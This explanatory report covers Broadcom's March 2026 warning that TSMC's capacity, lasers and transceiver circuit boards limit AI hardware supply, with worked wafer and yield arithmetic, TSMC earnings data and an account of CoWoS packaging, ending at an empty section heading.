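# Broadcom's warning about TSMC's capacity and the shortage of AI hardware

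## What Broadcom said in March 2026 and how an AI chip is made

On 24 March 2026, Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at the American chip company Broadcom, told reporters in Taipei that Broadcom's main manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), was reaching the limit of what it could produce. TSMC is the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) and the main producer of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Its customers also include Nvidia and Apple. Ramachandran added that lasers and circuit boards, which have little to do with TSMC, had run short too.

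Lee (2026) reported the remarks for the news agency Reuters in *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*. Ramachandran said TSMC was "hitting (production capacity) limits", though until a few years ago he would have called its capacity "infinite". TSMC would keep adding capacity into 2027, he said, but the limit had "choked the supply chain in 2026". Lasers were also scarce, even though several companies make them. Printed circuit boards, which carry and connect electronic components, had become an "unexpected" bottleneck. He was referring in particular to the small boards inside optical transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light and back so that machines can exchange data over fibre. The lead time for these boards, from order to delivery, had grown from about six weeks to six months. He said board makers in both Taiwan and China had also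 reached their capacity limits, but he did not name any.

He also said that many customers were signing agreements that reserve a supplier's capacity for as long as three to four years. He was not overly concerned about the industry, because he expected new entrants and expanded factories to ease the shortages over time. TSMC did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, but in January it had also described its capacity as tight and said it was working hard to narrow the gap between supply and demand.

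### Who was speaking

Broadcom's chief executive is Hock Tan, not Ramachandran. At least one outlet confused the two; BTW Media (2026) corrected its earlier article, which had attributed the warning to Tan. The earlier article also claimed that TSMC's packaging lines were full until late 2026 and were delaying Broadcom's deliveries. Neither claim appears in the Reuters account.

His actual job is narrower. He works in the Physical Layer Products division, which sells chips for the lowest level of a network, the one that carries the electrical or optical signal itself. According to Lightwave's *Broadcom raises the 400G/lane optical DSP stakes* (2026), he handles product management and marketing for high-speed networking chips from San Jose, California. The division's important product for AI is the optical digital signal processor, or DSP, a chip inside a transceiver that corrects the distortions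 copper and fibre introduce into a signal. In Laser Focus World's interview *Optical interconnects for AI/ML and data center networks*, he explained that a module combines a DSP from his division with lasers and light detectors from a sister division. He also said that TSMC makes one of his DSPs, for links shorter than 50 metres, on its 5-nanometre process, and another, for links of up to 10 kilometres, on its 3-nanometre process.

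This largely explains his list. A transceiver needs a DSP from TSMC, a laser and a small circuit board, the three things he said were short. The occasion also helps explain it. Liu (2026) reported in *Broadcom expects optical communication supply chain capacity issues to ease by 2027* that Broadcom was holding a media briefing on its announcements at the Optical Fiber Communication Conference, which had closed in Los Angeles on 19 March. The reporters had come to hear about data links, and he sells parts for those links.

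His evidence is therefore probably best on lasers and transceiver boards. A module maker that cannot get boards has no use for his DSPs, so he would hear about a shortage quickly. He speaks about TSMC as a customer who knows what his company asks for and gets but does not see the foundry's books. Lee quoted nothing from him about the memory chips that go into AI processors. A marketing director also has a commercial reason to mention scarcity, since it encourages customers to order early, although those customers can check a lead time given in weeks and months against their own orders.

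He was also describing the industry rather than Broadcom's position. BTW Media noted that the company had told investors on 4 March that it had secured the advanced wafers, memory and substrates it needed through 2028.

Later retellings added many details. Wallstreetcn's *AI Computing Power's Fatal Flaw!* (2026), published on 5 April, gave the transceiver boards their trade name, paddle cards, and reported that their shortage would ease no earlier than 2027. It also included figures that it did not attribute to Ramachandran, such as that less than 30 per cent of lasers were usable. One heading stated that board lead times had risen tenfold, although an increase from six weeks to six months is a little over fourfold.

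### Why the date matters

Broadcom gave this warning in March 2026. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom "has identified" optical components and circuit boards as supply limits. The article did not say when Broadcom said this or who spoke for the company, and it set the claim beside current news about TSMC's construction in Arizona, so a reader would naturally take it for a new warning.

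Broadcom's message had changed by October. KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital* (2026), a Reuters dispatch of 12 October, reports that Tan told a panel in Singapore that the company was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory and that capital would be the biggest constraint. Ramachandran's account of a choked supply chain is therefore good evidence about conditions in March but weak evidence about conditions at the end of the year. Dating it to October or December would make Broadcom appear to contradict its own chief executive.

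### What Broadcom makes, and what it has others make

Broadcom sells software for running large companies' computer systems, but most of its revenue now comes from chips. For the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion, of which $20.8 billion came from semiconductors, including $16.7 billion from AI semiconductors. Two quarters earlier, before Ramachandran spoke, AI semiconductor revenue had been $8.4 billion. Revenue is a rough guide to volume, since prices and the mix of products change too, but a doubling in six months shows that production was growing, and the limit he described was that orders were growing faster.

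Custom accelerators are the largest part of that AI business. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of training or running AI models. Nvidia sells its accelerators, called GPUs, to many buyers. Broadcom designs each of its accelerators, which it calls XPUs, with one customer for that customer's use. The best-known example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), an account of the company's September call with analysts, listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the main customers. Anthropic, an AI developer, receives TPUs through Broadcom, and Broadcom had just begun to ship OpenAI's first accelerator of its own, Jalapeno. XPUs made up 73 per cent of AI revenue in that quarter, or about $12 billion. The remaining revenue, roughly $4.5 billion, came from the rest of the AI range, which includes Ramachandran's DSPs.

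The rest is mostly networking. In a release ahead of the March conference, Broadcom (2026) advertised switches that direct traffic among accelerators, cards that connect servers to a network, DSPs and several types of laser. Broadcom therefore supplies many different parts for the same data centre, and a shortage of any one of them can delay its customers.

Broadcom's *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) says the company outsources most of its manufacturing and uses its own factories for a few specialised products, including lasers. It makes the lasers from gallium arsenide and indium phosphide, which emit light far better than silicon does, and does most of its manufacturing in such materials in the United States and Singapore. Its factories can therefore help ease a shortage of lasers, but not one of advanced silicon.

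Broadcom reported in its filing for the quarter to 3 May 2026 that TSMC had produced about 95 per cent of the wafers Broadcom bought from contract manufacturers in the first half of its financial year. Most of Broadcom's products are designed for one manufacturing process, typically at one particular factory or foundry. Starting reliable production with a new manufacturer is slow and often expensive, and may not be possible. Broadcom also warned that TSMC makes chips for Broadcom's competitors and could put them first at short notice. According to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026), Nvidia, a competitor that is reportedly TSMC's largest customer, had repeatedly signalled that it wanted a bigger allocation of wafers.

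### From a design to a data centre

An XPU starts as a design. The customer knows what its AI models need, and Broadcom contributes tested blocks of circuitry, such as processor cores and the connections that carry data on and off the chip. The finished design goes to the foundry as data files that describe the chip layer by layer.

TSMC then manufactures it in a fab, a chip factory. Machines build up many copies of the chip at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, which it sells as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Engineers have to rework a design before a fab can make it on a different node, so spare capacity on an old node does not help a customer whose chip needs a new one. In the remarks Lee quoted, Ramachandran spoke of TSMC's capacity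 in general and did not say which node was full.

A saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and the yield is 80 per cent, the customer pays for the whole wafer and gets 48 usable dies. Larger dies tend to have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a flaw, and AI accelerators use some of the largest dies in production. This is one reason why, as BTW Media put it, a reservation for wafers is not interchangeable with finished accelerators.

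A processor die also needs memory close by, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. Memory manufacturers supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several memory chips. Joining processor dies and HBM stacks into one component is called advanced packaging. TSMC's main method is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which uses different production lines from those that process the wafers.

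The "substrate" in that name is the package substrate, a small board with very fine wiring that forms the base of the package. The contacts on a piece of silicon are too small and close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the substrate spaces them widely enough for the board. The completed package then goes onto a printed circuit board along with power components and connectors. Substrates and circuit boards come from specialist manufacturers that plan their own investment, and TSMC cannot expand their capacity.

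One accelerator is of little use for a large AI model, so operators connect thousands of them. Over short distances they use copper cable. Broadcom advertised a version that reaches six metres, with electronics in the cable to boost the signal. For longer runs operators use optical fibre with a transceiver module at each end. The fastest modules Broadcom was promoting in March carry 1.6 terabits (1.6 trillion bits) a second. According to Lightwave, the company's newest DSP combines eight electrical lanes of 200 gigabits each into four lanes of 400, which halves the number of optical lanes in the module. Ramachandran told Laser Focus World that he wanted to bring a 1.6-terabit module below 23 watts, because power used by the links is not available for computing.

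The last stage is the data centre, where the operator installs racks of accelerators, switches and cables in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. At this scale, buyers count in gigawatts of power rather than in chips. CRN reported that Broadcom's plan for Anthropic in 2026 was one gigawatt of TPUs. Tan said on the same call that memory shortages and unfinished buildings could delay customers in switching on the hardware Broadcom had sold them.

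Servers require all these parts in the right proportions. If the industry has enough wafers for 100 servers in a given month, enough memory for 80 and enough transceivers for 90, it can complete only 80. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets total output, and more wafers would only add to stockpiles. If memory makers catch up, output rises to 90 and transceivers become the binding constraint, although their supply has not changed. Suppliers at several stages can all be sold out, with long waits for each part, while only one of them limits total output. Ramachandran called both TSMC's capacity and circuit boards bottlenecks, and in Lee's account he did not rank them.

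## Why advanced wafers ran short at TSMC

Ramachandran did not say which of TSMC's production lines had reached their limits. The evidence points mainly to N3, the 3-nanometre node. Chips for phones and personal computers had made up most of its output since 2023, and then nearly every designer of AI accelerators moved to it within about a year.

### What wafer capacity is

Chip companies measure a fab's capacity in wafers per month at a particular node. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) put N3 capacity at 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, rising to 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. These figures are an outside estimate by the investment firm Wedbush, reported by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times.

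Cleanroom space limits how many machines TSMC can install in a fab. A cleanroom is a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers. Within that space, output depends on the machines. They lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch part of the film away, and then start again on the next layer, so each wafer returns to the same kind of machine many times. If a fab's lithography machines can manage 600,000 passes a month and each wafer needs 20, the fab can finish 30,000 wafers a month. If a newer process needs 25 passes per wafer, the same machines can finish only 24,000.

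An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to process, sometimes longer. This does not in itself reduce monthly output, because a fab processes many wafers at once, but it delays any increase. If a fab starts extra wafers in January, it cannot ship them until about April. If TSMC made 150,000 N3 wafers a month and each took three months, it would have about 450,000 unfinished N3 wafers in its fabs at any moment.

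TSMC cannot easily use spare machines at an older node to make N3 wafers. Even if a customer reworked its design, the fab would have the wrong mix of equipment. The finest layers of an N3 chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a very short wavelength. N3 uses EUV on more layers than N5 does, and the first version of the 7-nanometre node, N7, did not use it at all. An N7 line therefore lacks the machines that N3 relies on most. An N5 line is much closer, so TSMC can convert one, but it has to add machines, change the process and prove that the wafers are good before selling them.

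New capacity also costs more with each generation. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that equipping a fab to make 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3. A14, the node after N2, will cost even more. The same budget therefore buys less monthly capacity than it did a generation earlier.

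### How many wafers an accelerator needs

A worked example shows why AI chips use up wafers so quickly. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual product. Take a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, where rectangular dies do not fit the circular edge. With d = 300 mm and S = 800 mm², the first term is about 88 and the second about 24, which leaves about 64 dies.

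Some of these dies have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and S is the die's area. With D = 0.1 and S = 8 cm², the average die has 0.8 defects, and e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, so about 29 of the 64 dies have no defects. If each accelerator contains two dies, one wafer supplies about 14 accelerators, and a million accelerators need roughly 70,000 wafers. On Wedbush's estimate, that is nearly half a month of TSMC's N3 production for all its customers.

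In practice, makers need fewer wafers than this. An accelerator contains many copies of the same small processing block, so a maker can switch off a faulty block and still sell the die. If this raised the usable share of dies to 80 per cent, a wafer would supply 51 dies and a million accelerators would need about 39,000 wafers. Even with no losses, they would need about 31,000.

By the same formulas, a wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone's main processor, and about 580 of them would have no defects at the same defect density. On these assumptions, one accelerator takes as much wafer as 40 phone chips. Three million extra phone chips would need about 5,000 wafers, while three million accelerators would need about 210,000, or roughly six weeks of TSMC's N3 production on Wedbush's estimate.

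### How accelerators filled a node built for phones

At the end of 2025, the biggest AI chips were still made on TSMC's older 5-nanometre generation, which includes its improved 4-nanometre processes. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* placed both Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and AMD's MI300 series in that generation. heise online's *Chip manufacturing*, from early 2026, presumed that the largest customers for the newer 3-nanometre node (N3) were Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which sell chips for phones and computers or, in Apple's case, the devices themselves.

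The most detailed account of what happened next is *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published on 12 March 2026, twelve days before Ramachandran's briefing. It said that N3 wafers had become one of the biggest limits on AI computing, and perhaps the biggest. According to the report, several companies were moving their AI accelerators to N3. Nvidia was going from Blackwell to Rubin, its first accelerator on N3. Google was moving its TPU fully to N3 with the seventh version, which was already in production in 2025. Amazon was doing the same with Trainium3, and Meta with its own accelerator at much lower volumes. AMD had moved earlier, with the MI350X, and planned to make some dies of its next accelerator on N3 and the rest on N2.

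Demand for N3 also came from chips other than accelerators, including the processors that run alongside Rubin and new network switches such as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Chiam and colleagues expected transceiver makers to start adopting 3-nanometre DSPs with Rubin. Ramachandran, who gave the warning, sells such DSPs, and his division's newest chips needed wafers from the same node as Broadcom's own TPUs and the accelerators of its largest competitor.

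TSMC had little room for this demand because of how it normally plans capacity. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that historically the company does not add capacity to a node that has reached its target. It also gives its newest node, which was N2 in 2026, priority for land in Taiwan, because producing a new node requires close work with research staff. Not expanding older nodes usually makes financial sense, since customers tend to move on to the next node and a fab earns its best margins once TSMC has written off the cost of the machines. But this approach does not allow for a node that becomes popular again three years after its launch.

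The size of TSMC's investment also contributed to the shortage. Chiam and colleagues pointed out that the great expansion of AI computing began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC reported spending $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, so TSMC would have had to decide between 2021 and 2023 to build a fab that would be at full output in 2026. ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period, and few people were forecasting orders on this scale.

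TSMC still had reason to be cautious in January, when Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, since spending $52 billion to $56 billion in a year without enough care would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. An empty fab costs TSMC almost as much as a full one, but much of the harm from a shortage falls on customers and AI developers, so a foundry in that position will tend to build too little.

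Higher prices might have brought supply and demand closer together, but TSMC chose not to rely on them. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, Wei said the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. When a seller holds its price below what the most eager buyers would pay, it has to allocate the goods some other way, and some buyers willing to pay that price still go short.

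Those buyers also could not switch quickly to another manufacturer. Wei said in January that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced technology fully and another one or two to raise production. He has an interest in saying so, but Broadcom, a TSMC customer, describes the same difficulty in its filings. Some companies had begun trying to use other manufacturers. According to Chiam and colleagues, Tesla had placed two chip programmes with Samsung, although it was also developing both with TSMC.

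### The evidence for an N3 shortage

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI products, including host processors and networking chips, would take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Phones and other processors would use the rest of the 2026 output. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it had to build more cleanroom space before installing more machines. Until then, any customer that wanted more wafers would have to take them from another customer's share.

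Which product uses which node is close to a matter of record, but the percentages come from SemiAnalysis's own models of the foundries and of accelerator production. The 2027 percentage also depends on how quickly phone makers move to N2. The article's other evidence is that computing power was hard to get. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, which were almost two generations old, and when the firm asked every specialist cloud provider it knew for a small cluster, everything was taken. This is good evidence of a shortage of accelerators, but a lack of memory or of finished data centres could cause the same shortage.

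TSMC gave better evidence five weeks later, on its April call. Wei said the company was adding N3 capacity, contrary to its usual practice, including three new fabs that would not produce in volume before 2027. TSMC would not commit billions of dollars to a three-year-old node unless it expected customers to use the new capacity. Asked by an analyst what was driving the demand, Wei said it was AI and high-performance computing.

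TSMC's quarterly results show the same shift. In the table below, the figures for the first three quarters come from TSMC's earnings calls, and those for the last come from *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. High-performance computing (HPC) is TSMC's category for processors and accelerators from laptops upwards.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
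|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, US$ billion | 33.7 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| N2, share of wafer revenue | none reported | none reported | 3% | 8% |
| N3, share of wafer revenue | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5, share of wafer revenue | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N7, share of wafer revenue | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| HPC, share of total revenue | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones, share of total revenue | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |

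N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25 to 33 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026 and overtook N5's, as analysts cited by TrendForce had expected. Revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $22 billion to about $32 billion over the same period. Phones lost share, but their revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

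N3's share fell from 28 to 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, even though Ramachandran said that quarter that TSMC was hitting its limits. The likely reason is timing. Phones were still a large part of N3's business, and TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11 per cent that quarter. TSMC's stock of unsold and unfinished goods grew from 74 to 80 days, which Huang attributed to the start of N2 and strong demand for N3. Wafers that TSMC started for AI customers early in the year would have added to its revenue only in the second or third quarter.

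The table has other weaknesses as a measure of scarcity. HPC, which is much broader than AI, made up 58 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while AI accelerators made up a percentage in the high teens. Revenue also changes with prices. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, N3 revenue rose by about 70 per cent from the first quarter to the third, far more than the 20 per cent increase in monthly capacity that Wedbush expected by early in the fourth quarter. Timing, prices and the mix of products must account for much of the difference, unless the capacity estimate is too low. Although the table can show who received the wafers, it can't show how many buyers went without, because a full fab earns the same whether its customers want 5 per cent more wafers or 50 per cent more.

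### TSMC's own account, January to July

Cloud companies had called TSMC a bottleneck before Broadcom did. In January, when an analyst asked Wei whether a lack of electricity might hold back data centres, he said he had asked the cloud companies the same question. They had told him that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck, and that he should attend to that first. Wei described TSMC's capacity as "very tight" and expected to work extremely hard in both 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap between supply and demand.

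In April he said that supply was still "very tight", although the company was bringing forward deliveries of machines wherever it could. On the same call Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, said that TSMC's customers all seemed to describe wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei did not dispute this, and said several times that there are "no shortcuts" to a new fab.

Wei's tone was lighter at a news conference after the annual shareholders' meeting on 4 June, but he still described a shortage. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), published in the Taipei Times, quotes him as saying "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" and calling supply "a little bit tight". He also said that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply, and he described the year's growth as insane. He added that restrictions were everywhere and that the whole supply chain had been unprepared.

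By July the gap between demand and supply was, in Wei's words, "so big" that TSMC was rushing to build new fabs in Taiwan, the United States and Japan. Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said that he and others assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 per cent above what TSMC could supply, and he asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was very big and declined to give a number, so the range is an assumption among analysts rather than TSMC's estimate. Apart from commercial secrecy, Wei had reason to be vague because he doubted that his customers' forecasts could all come true together.

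Ramachandran and Wei agreed that customers wanted more than TSMC could make, but they differed in emphasis. Ramachandran described TSMC as "hitting" limits that had "choked" everyone downstream. Wei spoke of tight supply and a gap that TSMC was working to narrow. This wording suited his position, since he had to keep customers from leaving for Samsung or Intel while assuring investors that demand was strong. He did not address the word "bottleneck" on TSMC's behalf until June, when he presented it as something the company was trying to avoid.

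Ramachandran's version can also mislead readers into thinking that output had stopped growing. TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose 12 per cent from the first quarter to the second and 16 per cent from the second to the third. "Choked the supply chain" is a stronger claim than anything Wei said, and whether it is true depends partly on how scarce the other components were.

### Quick remedies and what limits them

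New fabs take years to build, so TSMC tried to make more N3 wafers in its existing ones. Wei listed the company's methods in almost the same words in January, April and July. TSMC has not published how many wafers each method adds.

The most direct method is to convert machines from N5 to N3. TSMC was already doing so "wherever necessary" in January, and in April Wei named its site in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, as the location. Conversion is quicker than building a new fab because the cleanroom already exists and the two nodes share many kinds of machine. But every converted machine stops making N5 wafers, and TSMC had none to spare. N5 brought in more revenue than any other node in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia used it to make Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. If TSMC had converted too quickly, it would have reduced the supply of wafers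 for one generation of accelerators to make the next. N3 also needs more processing per wafer, so a converted line produces fewer wafers than before.

There is no sign that TSMC went that far. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36 to 28 per cent between the first and third quarters, but total revenue grew enough to keep N5's revenue roughly level. It was about $13 billion a quarter, assuming wafer revenue grew in proportion to total revenue.

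TSMC can also move some of the work to other fabs without moving machines. Wei called this flexible support among N7, N5 and N3, and Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC was shifting certain layers of N3 wafers to other fabs. A chip's transistors and the first layers of wiring above them need the most precise machines, but a line for an older node can often add the thicker wiring near the top. Moving those upper layers frees machine time in the N3 fab. An N7 line cannot make the finest layers, so TSMC can shift no more work to it once only those remain. If EUV machines are what limit the N3 fab, moving its coarse layers frees floor space and other equipment but not the EUV machines.

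The least visible remedy is to get more from each fab. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run at more than 100 per cent of its capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because a fab's stated capacity allows for some idle time and maintenance, and engineers can reduce both. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own fabs had raised productivity by 1 or 2 per cent, which he described as free to the company. A 2 per cent rise in N3 production would add 3,000 wafers a month, enough for about 43,000 accelerators in the example above. But fabs cannot postpone maintenance indefinitely, and a crowded line has less slack to recover when a machine breaks down, so unfinished wafers wait longer between steps. These gains are also small compared with a gap that Wei called very big.

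TSMC is also closing old fabs. Wei said in April that it would wind down Fab 2, which processes 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which processes 8-inch wafers, and use the space to support "leading-edge applications". This frees space but little equipment, because machines for those sizes cannot handle the 12-inch (300 mm) wafers that N3 uses. Wei also did not promise that the space would go to N3. Taiwanese press reports in January suggested that TSMC would convert older plants to advanced packaging. When an analyst asked him about the reports, he confirmed the cuts in 6-inch and 8-inch capacity but did not say what would replace it. Demand for older kinds of chip also limits how many old fabs TSMC can close. In July Wei said that power-management chips were short because AI data centres need so many of them, and these chips come from nodes that are decades old. By then TSMC was increasing its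 capacity for some older kinds of chip.

Most of these measures need new machines, which were hard to get. According to Wang, Wei said in June that equipment for advanced chips was in short supply and that the equipment makers blamed their own suppliers for a lack of components. Six weeks later, however, Huang told investors that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. The two statements may be compatible if Huang meant plans for later years and Wei meant deliveries that TSMC wanted sooner. Wei also said in July that TSMC was paying more for its machines.

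TSMC could also use wafers meant for phones to make accelerators, without building or converting anything. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' orders at 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026 and thought phone makers would order less as rising memory prices made phones more expensive. If 5 per cent of those wafers went to accelerators, TSMC could make about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more seventh-generation TPUs. If 25 per cent did, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. The larger TPU figure implies about 73,000 wafers per million TPUs, close to the 70,000 in the worked example. A million Rubins would take about twice as many.

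Phone makers' orders did not fall that readily. Wei said in January that TSMC's customers had not changed their behaviour, because they mostly sell expensive phones whose buyers care less about the price of memory. In April he acknowledged that the overall market had softened slightly but said that expensive phones were still doing better. The fall in smartphone revenue during the first half of the year suggests that some wafers did go from phone makers to AI customers, though phone sales usually dip after the holidays and the figures cover every node. Chiam and colleagues described TSMC as a "kingmaker" that was giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, while Wei insisted that it does not play favourites. Larger and faster-growing orders could produce the same result without any deliberate preference. Buyers could turn extra wafers into extra accelerators only if they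 could also get enough memory and advanced packaging.

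## Advanced packaging, the step after the wafer

TSMC's packaging lines, which join processor dies to their memory, also ran short of capacity in 2026. On TSMC's July call, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

### Why memory sits beside the processor

In an ordinary computer, the processor and its memory are separate components a few centimetres apart on a circuit board. An accelerator needs several terabytes (trillion bytes) of data a second, much more than that arrangement can deliver. HBM reaches such speeds mainly by having many connections. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, so a processor with eight of the newest stacks needs more than 16,000 lines. A circuit board can't fit that many lines in so small a space, and longer lines also use more power.

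Chip makers therefore place the dies and HBM stacks side by side, millimetres apart, on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese trade article from July 2026, describes three versions of CoWoS, a packaging method TSMC introduced in 2011. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of copper wiring and polymer. CoWoS-L, now the main version, uses small pieces of silicon, called bridges, only where neighbouring dies exchange data, and organic material elsewhere. It costs less than a large silicon interposer and bends less.

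### How TSMC assembles a package

In CoWoS-S, TSMC first makes the interposers, several to a wafer. It etches narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with copper and builds fine wiring on top. The copper columns, known as through-silicon vias, will later carry power and signals to the underside. Meanwhile TSMC tests the processor dies and discards the bad ones, and the memory maker tests its stacks before shipping them.

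A machine then places the good dies and stacks on the interposer wafer, which explains the "chip on wafer" in the name. Tens of thousands of tiny solder balls called microbumps connect them to the wiring below. TSMC heats the wafer to melt the solder, fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper columns show, and adds larger solder bumps there. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own processors and memory. After a test, TSMC or a contractor mounts each module on a package substrate, fits a lid that carries heat away, and tests the result again.

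Parts can fail at most of these steps. A microbump may not join, or it may touch its neighbour, and bubbles in the resin leave joints without support. Heat makes these steps harder because silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts, and according to *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026), each package goes through three rounds of soldering. A Reuters report reposted on the forum SemiWiki in April said large packages can bend and crack. Ian Cutress, an analyst at the consultancy More Than Moore, said Nvidia's Rubin had run into these problems.

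If TSMC finds a bad die before assembly, it can discard that die alone. After assembly, it usually cannot take the package apart and reuse the rest, so one bad joint can waste every good part in it. According to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026), TSMC reports packaging yields above 98 per cent for its largest CoWoS product. At 98 per cent, making a million working accelerators, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, would mean about 20,000 failed packages. These would waste about 41,000 processor dies and 163,000 HBM stacks, both of which are scarce. At 90 per cent, about 111,000 packages would fail, wasting 222,000 dies and 889,000 stacks.

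Yields are also harder to maintain as packages include more parts. If each part has a 99.8 per cent chance of joining correctly, 98 per cent of packages with ten parts will work, but only 94 per cent of those with thirty.

### The reticle limit

A reticle is the plate that carries the pattern a lithography machine projects onto a wafer. The machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at once, and repeats the exposure across the wafer. A die normally can't be larger than one exposure. Designers who want a bigger processor put several dies on one interposer, which then has to be larger than a single exposure. TSMC can make such an interposer by joining the wiring of neighbouring exposures or by using the bridges of CoWoS-L. The industry gives the size of these packages in reticles.

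According to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October 2026 call, Wei said TSMC was producing five-reticle packages in volume and developing versions of nine and fourteen. He thought no other company could yet make the five-reticle size. TSMC gave the figure as 5.5 at its technology events earlier in the year, so Wei was probably rounding. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC expects to start making the fourteen-reticle version, with room for 20 HBM stacks, in 2028, and one with room for 24 in 2029. The nine-reticle version is presumably the 9.5-reticle package that TSMC announced in April 2025. Converge Digest reported then that it would hold up to 12 stacks and reach volume production in 2027.

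Larger packages use up capacity out of proportion to their area. Suppose interposers are square and TSMC lays them out in a regular grid, so that a saw can cut them apart in straight lines. A 5.5-reticle interposer covers about 4,720 square millimetres, with sides of 68.7 millimetres. A three-by-three grid has a diagonal of 291 millimetres, so nine just fit on a 300 mm wafer. A 14-reticle interposer covers about 12,010 square millimetres, with sides of 109.6 millimetres. A two-by-two grid would have a diagonal of 310 millimetres, which is too long, so the wafer holds only two. Staggered rows would allow one more in each case.

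The larger interposer has about two and a half times the area of the smaller one, but making the same number takes four and a half times as many wafers. A factory that could process 130,000 wafers a month would make almost 1.2 million of the smaller packages, or 260,000 of the larger. Each larger package would have more computing power, so total computing power would fall less than the number of packages. But even if a package's computing power rose in proportion to its interposer's area, each wafer would supply only 57 per cent as much. Designers accept this loss because dies in one package can exchange data faster, and with less power, than dies in separate packages.

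The finished interposers cover about 60 per cent of the wafer in the first case and 34 per cent in the second. 黃 puts the current figure at about 45 per cent, without giving a source.

These wafers are also different from the N3 wafers that carry the processors. In the earlier example, one N3 wafer with 80 per cent of its dies usable supplied processors for about 25 accelerators. If each accelerator used a 5.5-reticle interposer, packaging those 25 would take almost three CoWoS wafers. TSMC can therefore need more CoWoS wafers than N3 wafers to produce the same accelerators.

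### How much capacity there is

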